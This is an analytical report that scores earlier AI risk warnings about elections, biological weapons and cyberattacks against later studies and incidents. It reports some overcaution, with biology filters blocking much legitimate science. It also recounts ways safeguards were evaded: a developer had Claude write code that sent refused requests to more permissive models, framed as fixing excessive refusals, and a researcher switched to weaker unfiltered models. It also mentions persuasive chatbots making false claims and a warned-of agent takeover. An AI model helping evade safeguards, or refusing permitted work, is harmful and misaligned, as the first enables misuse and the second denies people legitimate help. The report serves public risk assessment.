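ChatGPT revived the worry. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether companies, governments, campaigns or foreign actors might use language models to predict what voters think and then steer them. According to the rush transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*, Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern". His concern included the models' broader ability to manipulate and persuade, and to deliver "interactive disinformation" one-on-one. He was worried now because "we're gonna face an election next year and these models are getting better". CNN (2023) also reported this remark.

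The warning therefore covers the period up to the US election of November 5, 2024. Altman did not say how likely or how large the harm would be. He also hedged, telling Hawley that people had learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop arrived and that this would be "like that, but on steroids". He said coping with it would take responsible companies, regulation and public education.

Altman's later remarks varied in strength. In an August post that Futurism quotes, he was "nervous" about future elections "at least until everyone gets used to it", but he predicted without qualification that personalized persuasion combined with generated media "is going to be a powerful force". In November he said nobody knew for sure how big the effect would be (Deschamps, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises concerns about AI’s effect on future elections*).

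Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was blunter. In June 2023 he expected a campaign in which "you can't trust anything that you see or hear" (Axios, *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election*, 2023). He also said that "the 2024 elections are going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from AI fakes (Fox Business, *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess'*). By October he was forecasting that fake material would flood elections in India, the United States and Europe (Harvard Gazette, *A tech warning*, 2023). Schmidt's forecasts are cruder than Altman's but easier to score, because the 2024 elections could prove them wrong.

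### What researchers counted in 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide during 2024. They judged whether each case involved an intent to deceive and, if so, estimated what the same fake would have cost without AI.

Half the cases, 39, involved no deceptive intent. They included parodies, chatbots that got facts wrong, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Every deceptive fake could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Fakes made without AI, called "cheap fakes", were also far more common. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims in the US election, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI ones, and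 in Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

In the best-known case, a robocall in January 2024 used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated the scheme on that scale, and it is unclear whether the call stopped anyone from voting.

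A dollar is much less than a voice actor charges, so OpenAI was right in 2019 that the cost of making fakes was falling. Its claim about the cost of running a disinformation campaign was weaker. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the expensive part has always been getting a falsehood in front of people who will believe it, rather than making it. Those people mostly agree with it already and are not very picky about quality.

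Their review has weak spots. The database covers only the cases that somebody noticed, and synthetic text in private messages is hard to notice. But a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which began a few months earlier, has 133 entries, so the order of magnitude is probably right. A cost of a few hundred dollars per fake is reassuring only if people make a few fakes, and the original fear was about thousands. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that there would be no AI misinformation crisis, so, like Clark, they were judging their own prediction.

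The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached a similar conclusion by monitoring public reporting during several campaigns and counting AI fakes that went viral. Its security researchers confirmed 16 in the British general election of July 2024, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to Europarabct. An earlier count, described by TechInformed, had found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. In the US presidential campaign, the Institute's researchers found volumes that were "far higher" but "still relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

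In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. This doesn't show that they had no effect, since counting viral posts doesn't measure how many votes they changed. But there were only 16 viral cases, and they would have had to be extraordinarily persuasive to swing a national vote.

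Stockwell did find other kinds of harm. People made pornographic fakes of female British politicians, several of whom described their distress. Voters were also unsure whether to believe genuine material. One British candidate received abuse because his profile picture looked edited and a rumor spread that he did not exist. Stockwell blames that incident partly on exaggerated talk about AI and elections, which makes it a small example of harm caused by warnings.

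The precautions Altman called for may have helped, though probably only at the margin. Google and OpenAI, for example, stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the US campaign. But Meta's Llama models had been open to anyone since 2023, and Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no large-scale persuasion of voters with those either.

### Does a chatbot change votes?

Most of the fakes that researchers counted were pictures, audio or video. Altman had been at least as worried about a model that argues with voters one at a time. In December 2025, two teams published large experiments on this.

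In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to chat with a model that argued for either Harris or Trump, about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved 1.5 points toward him. The 3.9-point shift is roughly four times what earlier researchers had measured for video ads in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. When the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people, opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

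The other team, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, studied political issues instead of candidates. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models worked by making many factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

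Altman was right that a chatbot can persuade people. He had stressed personalization, but the persuasion apparently came mostly from the many plausible factual claims the chatbot made.

These results are still far from showing that a chatbot could change an election. Both teams recruited people to sit through a political conversation, whereas a campaign has to get voters to start one. Moving someone a few points on a preference scale also doesn't necessarily change their vote. If a campaign drew 2% of the electorate into such a chat and one in 25 of them switched sides, which are generous assumptions, 0.08% of voters would switch. That would move the margin by 0.16 points, which matters only in a very close race, and the other side could do the same.

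The first of those obstacles may be shrinking. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) describes a survey of American voters in which one in five planned to ask AI about a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary. Those voters start the conversation themselves, and the assistants they use have no instruction to push a candidate. But advocacy groups on both left and right have begun to study how to influence the answers.

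### The 2026 midterms

AI-made political content became common in the United States two years after Schmidt expected it. Xinhua reports that by October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project said the new total was "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect.

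The rise is real, but the dollar figure counts spending on ads whether or not they deceive anyone. In one ad, a Republican candidate for governor embraces Hillary Clinton, and few viewers will have mistaken it for news footage. Other ads were more misleading. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, made a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Collins's spokesperson defended it as a way to get past lopsided media coverage, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) notes that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns.

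These were campaigns acting openly, with lawyers and advertising budgets. Hawley had mentioned campaigns in his question to Altman, but in 2023 the public mainly feared anonymous fakes that anyone could make. The law has not adapted to this change. Most state laws on political deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

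In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped a covert Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets had published them. The case, described in Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026), closely matches two of the misuses OpenAI had imagined in 2019: misleading news articles and online impersonation. Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice tested popular chatbots between February and August and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. In other tests quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), several chatbots produced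 realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

Nobody yet knows whether any of this changed an election result. Researchers who met in Washington just before the midterms still had basic questions about how effective AI is in politics, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Studies of the 2024 elections took months to appear, and studies of the midterms may take at least as long.

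### Harm that came later, in another form

People who defend the early warnings often reply that the harm did come, but later and in other areas. They point to fraud, fake sexual images and the mass of low-quality text on the internet, all of which are real. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed that criminals had used fake voices and images to trick it out of about $25 million. The Alan Turing Institute found that people used AI during the 2025 elections for financial scams and attempts to lower turnout, and that fakes had become harder to debunk.

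This supports a warning only if the speaker warned about it. OpenAI's 2019 list included impersonation and phishing and set no deadline, so later fraud can fairly be counted in its favor, though only as a modest success given what Clark conceded about timing and scale. The list did not include low-quality text written for money, so anyone who now counts that as a correct prediction is adding it after the fact.

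For the 2023 warnings, the reply mostly cites harms other than the ones predicted. Altman was answering a question about elections, and gave the next year's election as his reason for concern. The Hong Kong fraud was unrelated to elections. The sexual fakes of British politicians are a harder case, because they hurt real people and appeared during an election in the period he warned about. But their makers were harassing women, and Altman had described manipulating voters. The attempts to lower turnout in 2025 are much closer to what he meant, and it seems right to count them as the predicted harm arriving late.

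One way to judge a warning is to ask whether acting on it would have prepared people for the harm that came. A government that took Altman's advice in 2023 would have required labels on AI content. Labels would have helped with the campaign ads of 2026 but not with fraud, because a criminal impersonating a finance director does not label the call. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point when they set aside the scams in their data, since stopping scams means finding and removing networks of scammers, which is a different job from protecting elections.

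### Scores

No speaker gave a probability, so there are no Brier scores to compute. The table uses the four outcome levels from the start of the report.

| Warning | Window | Highest level reached, and when | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019: people could use models like GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | None | GPT-2 itself: ability in tests, 2019. Later models: real harm through impersonation, by 2024 | Can't be scored |
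| Altman, May 2023: AI could manipulate voters, including one-on-one | To November 5, 2024 | Attempted misuse, January 2024 (the Biden robocall). One-on-one persuasion: controlled study, 2024 | On time for ability, early for harm to elections |
| Schmidt, June to October 2023: AI fakes will flood the 2024 elections | 2024 | Attempted misuse, 2024, in small numbers | About two years early on volume in the US |

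Whether Altman's warning was accurate depends on how one reads it. If "a significant area of concern" meant that the ability would exist by the election, the Nature experiment supports him, and his team foresaw it more than a year ahead. If he meant that voters would face a serious campaign of AI persuasion in 2024, he was wrong, because neither Kapoor and Narayanan nor Stockwell describes anyone who used a chatbot to argue voters out of their choice. His hedges fit the first reading better, but the senators had more reason to hear the second, because an election was eighteen months away and they had a request for regulation to consider.

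## Warnings about biological weapons

Amodei's warning about biology in July 2023 was more precise than the election warnings from Altman and Schmidt, who never said exactly what would count as a manipulated election. He told senators in writing that there was "a substantial risk" that the AI systems of two to three years later "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces", but only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The missing pieces were steps in using biology to do harm that require rare expertise and can't be learned from Google or a textbook.

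He described a risk, not a certainty, and the period he gave ended on July 25, 2026. Elsewhere in the testimony he was less cautious. He called the medium-term dangers, of which this was the main one, risks "we will face in two to three years", and wrote that coming advances in science would "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc". A senator who remembered those lines would have expected the danger to arrive.

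### Where the two to three years came from

Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, testing whether the models of the day could supply the difficult steps. The models supplied some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". The rest of the forecast was extrapolation. Amodei wrote that multiplying the number of chips used to train an AI system, the speed of the chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms gives a rough measure of the system's power. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year.

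At the slow end of those ranges, power grows each year by a factor of 2 × √2 × 2, or about 5.7. At the fast end, it grows by a factor of 5 × 2 × 2, or 20. Power would grow 32-fold in two years at the slow rate and 8,000-fold in three years at the fast rate.

Even the low figure is a large increase, so Amodei had good grounds for expecting much better models, but weaker grounds for expecting them to give reliable help with laboratory work. His measure counts what goes into training, and nobody had shown how much that would improve this kind of help. Outsiders also could not check the starting point, because he described Anthropic's findings only in general terms. He had good reason to do so, since the details might have helped an attacker.

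### Little uplift in 2024

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI published some of the first studies to include a comparison group, which the MIT exercise had lacked. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-4 to half of 100 biology experts and students. Those who had it scored slightly higher, but the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

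Neither result is evidence against Amodei's warning, because he had said that the models of 2023 were unreliable and the earliest date in his window was still a year and a half away. Both teams also tested only a small part of what an attacker would have to do, and a plausible plan can still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that most public studies with human participants, including these two, covered planning and looking things up.

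### In 2025 the labs act before they are sure

By 2025 the large labs had set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they said they would add safeguards. Anthropic acted on its biological threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. These included measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

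Anthropic called this "a precautionary decision". Its models' scores had risen so far that its staff could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's own trials, in which novices worked on acquiring a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trials showed notable uplift, but criticizes earlier studies of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants.

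OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on the web. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology under its own safety framework. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies added safeguards because they could not show that a model was safe, even though they had not shown that it was dangerous. This reversal of the usual burden of proof is sensible when a missed threat could kill a great many people, but it makes the decisions poor evidence that the danger had arrived. They show that the labs' tests had become too easy for the models to provide any reassurance. Headlines about these safeguards can easily give the impression that a company had caught its model helping to build a weapon.

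The 2025 decisions were also narrower than they may sound. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, explained that the company's 2025 safeguards mainly aimed to keep novices from recreating known weapons. It said tests had clearly shown that the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research.

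### Two studies, similar models, different results

In February 2026 two teams published much larger studies of novices. They tested nearly the same AI models and came to very different results.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Tasks | Practical work in a laboratory over eight weeks | Questions and programming tasks on a computer, for up to 13 hours each |
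| Main models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Claude Opus 4 from halfway through |
| Age of the models at publication | Mostly nine to twelve months; the two late additions, six | Nine to twelve months |
| Safety filters | Off | On |
| Main result | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Over 17% accuracy with AI, about 5% without |

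Hong's team recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers taught them no biology and told them what to produce but not how. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use chatbots as well. The three core tasks used a harmless virus to simulate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

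Four of the 77 people with chatbots finished all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The chatbot group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, which included a preliminary exercise and a final measurement. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with chatbots and 55.3% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant.

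Other results also suggested modest help. Chatbot users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong's team pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

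So few people finished in either group that the finding of "no significant difference" on the core tasks does not rule out a useful amount of help from chatbots. If chatbots had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with these completion rates would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. The researchers had planned for much higher rates, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected far more people to finish. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large labs, though the funders had no authority over the design.

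Zhang's team gave its novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people with no science background answered questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI.

Novices were about three and a half times as accurate with AI, which is a large increase. The headline figure is 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but these numbers are odds ratios. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

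Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of questions for which Zhang's team had experts' scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.49, experts 0.33 and novices with AI 0.25. People in both studies seem to have used the models less effectively than they could have. In Hong's trial, those who used chatbots more did not do better at growing cells.

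Hong's low completion rates can explain at most part of the disagreement. If AI had multiplied the odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 people with chatbots would have finished the core tasks, but only four did. The models were also too similar to explain the gap. The difference in safety filters would, if anything, have helped the people in the laboratory, who used models with their filters off.

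A better explanation is that the tasks differ. Answering a question requires only the right answer, but laboratory work has to be done by hand over several days, and one contaminated sample can ruin a week's work even if the advice was good. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video can show how to do the physical steps. Over the eight weeks, participants with chatbots lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

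The models also often recommended the wrong sequences and materials in the part of Hong's trial that required analyzing genetic sequences, where precision mattered most. Chatbot users ordered supplies sooner than other participants but were no more likely to order the right ones.

One result from Zhang's team suggests a further reason. In a long virology task, novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without, so AI didn't help. The researchers had given all of them the key scientific paper, and suspect that the novices didn't need AI because they no longer had to find the knowledge. This result is harder to interpret because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests. But if the researchers are right, mid-2025 models helped novices mostly by finding expert knowledge for them, and less by helping them apply it.

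In his written warning, Amodei predicted that AI would supply the missing knowledge, and that this could give more people the technical capability for an attack. Zhang's results support the first prediction, and Hong's cast doubt on whether the second follows from it. Neither study included the models on sale at the end of the period his prediction covered.

### The models of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it defined CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 as the ability to functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. Amodei's 2023 warning is closer to CB-1 because it concerned people who lack expertise. But he had said that AI might supply all the missing pieces for a large-scale attack, which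 is more than the meaningful help CB-1 requires.

In June 2026, weeks before the window closed, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. In the system card, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty".

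Anthropic released the next version in two forms on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the evidence from the system card and agrees with that judgment.

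That evidence comes largely from an exercise in which teams, some of them experts, used the model on difficult scientific projects. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work. The estimate for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report had ever scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model, such as treating a minor variation on existing work as new.

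Mythos 5.2 apparently saved experts weeks of work on plans that would probably not have succeeded. The participants' statements also deserve some caution, because after several weeks in a laboratory, the people in Hong's trial changed their minds about how useful chatbots were.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that its method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the company depends on evaluations that take a lot of expert labor, and notes that its newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the company's recent policy changes. The change may be an improvement, but it makes it harder to compare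 findings that different models have "not crossed" the threshold.

Anthropic acts before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that the company added protections against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it judged that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. The essay proposes intermediate warning levels based on how much a model eases particular bottlenecks, which would give outsiders more to check than a yes-or-no judgment.

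### Five cases from September 2026

Until September 2026, the public had almost no evidence about attempts to misuse AI in biology. Anthropic wrote in its threat report that, as far as it knew, no private company had published evidence of people potentially misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The report then described five cases, leaving out names, countries and techniques.

The first began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed work at a military research institute to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that was secretly giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer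 then had Claude write much of the code to send biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them, describing this to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals.

In another case, a researcher abroad exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu in mammals. Filters blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the company's weakest. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical.

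The filters did not stop the other three. One, a reseller's customer, had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and its stated aim was to weaken a virus, which has obvious medical uses. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with the stated aim of making medicines. One of them told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins and proteins vague in progress reports for a national program.

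Anthropic conceded that in such technical fields "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". A study of how a virus evades the immune system can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientist may not know which purpose the work will serve. The company cited the Soviet program Biopreparat, where thousands of researchers worked on biological weapons and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. It did not claim that the scientists in its five cases intended harm, and it said the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

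Press coverage was more dramatic. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, described "several potential plots" but also reported the uncertainty about intent. The physician Gounder wrote in *Anthropic report* (2026) that the company had "blocked five concerning chats". But Anthropic's filters allowed most of the work in three of the cases, and the bird flu researcher got weeks of help from weaker models before Anthropic banned the account.

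Anthropic had picked these five cases because they were notable. When its staff searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions, they found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The people in the five cases were working scientists, several with state support, whereas Amodei's 2023 warning was about people without such expertise. If the cases point to a danger, it is that AI could speed up existing state programs.

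There appears to be no publicly known biological attack in which AI helped. Anthropic describes none in its threat report, though an example would have supported its argument for stronger safeguards. This doesn't prove that none has happened, since a company sees only its own users' activity and investigators may never learn what an attacker asked a chatbot.

### Scoring the 2023 warning

Amodei gave no probability, so his warning cannot be given a Brier score. Events have matched it to a different degree at each of the four levels.

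| Level | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in tests | Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons, June 2026 | On time, though "all the missing pieces" remains unproven |
| Help in a controlled study | Large gains on computer tasks and no significant gain on core laboratory tasks, both with models from 2025 | On time for knowledge, not shown for practical ability |
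| Attempted misuse | Five cases of suspicious research, at least three of them from May 2026; intent unknown | Not established |
| Real harm | No publicly known attack | Has not happened |

The company that gave the warning also made the judgment in the first row, partly as a precaution. But outside evidence points the same way. Zhang and colleagues, who work mostly at the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and universities, found that models from 2025 often beat experts on written biology problems without any human help.

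At the hearing, Amodei spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out" large attacks. Nothing in the public record shows that this had happened by July 2026. The written version of his warning, which was about capability, is better supported. But the best laboratory evidence shows at most a modest gain for novices, which is less than someone who read "greatly widen" in 2023 would have expected by now.

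### Safeguards, or exaggerated tests?

Anthropic could reply that no harm came because the labs built the guardrails Amodei had called for. The bird flu case partly supports this, since filters kept a determined researcher on weak models for weeks. If Anthropic is right that those models helped little, the filters significantly reduced the help the researcher got.

But safeguards can't explain why novices with chatbots did no better on the core tasks in Hong's trial, because the models in that trial had their filters off. The filters on public models were not much of an obstacle either, by Zhang's account. Among participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of having trouble getting past them. (The summary at the head of the paper says these people "reported little difficulty", which is stronger, as some may just not have mentioned it.)

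Anthropic's own filters also had gaps in coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are unlikely to be attackers, so the absence of known harm from those chats is weak evidence of what the filters achieve with the public. The gap shows that a company can announce a safeguard and leave part of its traffic uncovered for eleven months.

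People can also turn to other models, as the platform in the first case did with refused requests. Anthropic warns that rivals who train models on Claude's answers can copy dangerous abilities without the safeguards. If a capable model with weak filters is available anywhere, strict filters on Claude can only slow people down.

Critics of the warnings can cite Hong and colleagues, who conclude that good scores on written biology tests may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. Critics can also point to the low feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2, which suggest something similar about experts' plans. For novices using 2025 models, their case is stronger than the case for the warnings.

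*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND publication, argues that safety assessments create a false sense of security by putting too much weight on tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by practice or from a teacher. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. This example supports only part of the argument because it involves explosives rather than viruses.

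Hong's trial gives them some support, though. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it seems to require a teacher, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. The later tasks were much harder than expected, which suggests experts are not very good at guessing where a beginner will get stuck.

The absence of attacks is weak evidence for either side, because large biological attacks are so rare. Suppose that people attempted one every 20 years on average without AI, and that AI doubled the rate. The chance of three years passing without an attempt would be 86% without AI and 74% with it. Because such a period is likely in both cases, it only slightly favors the view that AI adds no risk, and it can't show that safeguards are working.

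Safeguards also hinder researchers who mean no harm. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, while continuing to restrict areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The original filters had evidently been blocking much legitimate science. Anthropic now favors giving only vetted users access to its models' strongest biological abilities, because a filter can't detect a virologist's intent.

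A repeat of Hong's trial with a 2026 model, again with the filters off, would be more informative than another year without an attack. If many more novices finished the core tasks, Amodei would have been right about practical ability too, and the remaining question would be how much later than he predicted it arrived. If they still got stuck on the lab work, it would be hard to keep treating high scores on written tests as a sign that amateurs are close to making a weapon.

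## Warnings about cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen every day, unlike large biological attacks, so there are hundreds of reported cases against which to check warnings about AI-assisted hacking. But it is hard to tell what the AI contributed, because most of the people in those cases would probably have been hacking anyway.

### From "could" to "months"

The first warnings were vague. In March 2023 Altman told ABC News that people could use AI models for cyberattacks now that the models were getting better at writing code, but he gave no date. OpenAI gave a milder assessment of GPT-4 that month, saying the model could draft phishing emails and explain some software flaws but was no better than existing tools at breaking into systems. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five state-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models, but OpenAI still said its models could give only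 limited help.

The tone changed in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that a state-linked group had used Claude to run most of a spying campaign. Feedbagel's *Analysis of First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign Detected in 2025* reprints the company's comment that it had expected such abilities to keep developing but was struck by "how quickly they have done so at scale". Clark, by contrast, had admitted that he expected misuse of GPT-2 too soon. Anthropic cited no dated forecast, so it is impossible to say how far off its expectations were.

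OpenAI followed in December 2025 with a warning about its coming models. Its newest model had solved 76% of a set of capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver hacks a practice system to find hidden text, up from 27% for an earlier model in August. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High" hacking ability under its safety framework. A model with that rating can build working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI did not name a month, but a warning about its next few models implies a short timeframe.

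On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would give it only to selected organizations. Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely. It expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. It gave no specific timeframe for either prediction.

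The next warning came on June 22 from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) said that the most advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. The agencies have no AI models to sell, so their agreement with the labs carries some weight, although they did not say how much of their evidence came from the labs.

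The agencies' statement is unclear about what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 would become broadly available. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale, with safeguards, nearly two weeks earlier, so on this reading the agencies must have meant the same abilities without the safeguards. Elsewhere in the statement, they used the same contrast between months and years to make a weaker claim about how quickly assumptions about cyber risk go out of date.

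Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) called the statement light on details and mostly a repetition of standard security advice. The agencies conceded that their recommendations were not new. They told companies to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems and limit who can access important ones. A company that followed this advice would have wasted little if the agencies' date turned out to be too early.

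In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating other software, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. This is the most alarming of the warnings that gave a timeframe, though it is more about loss of control than misuse. The 12 months end in September 2027.

### The spying campaign of 2025

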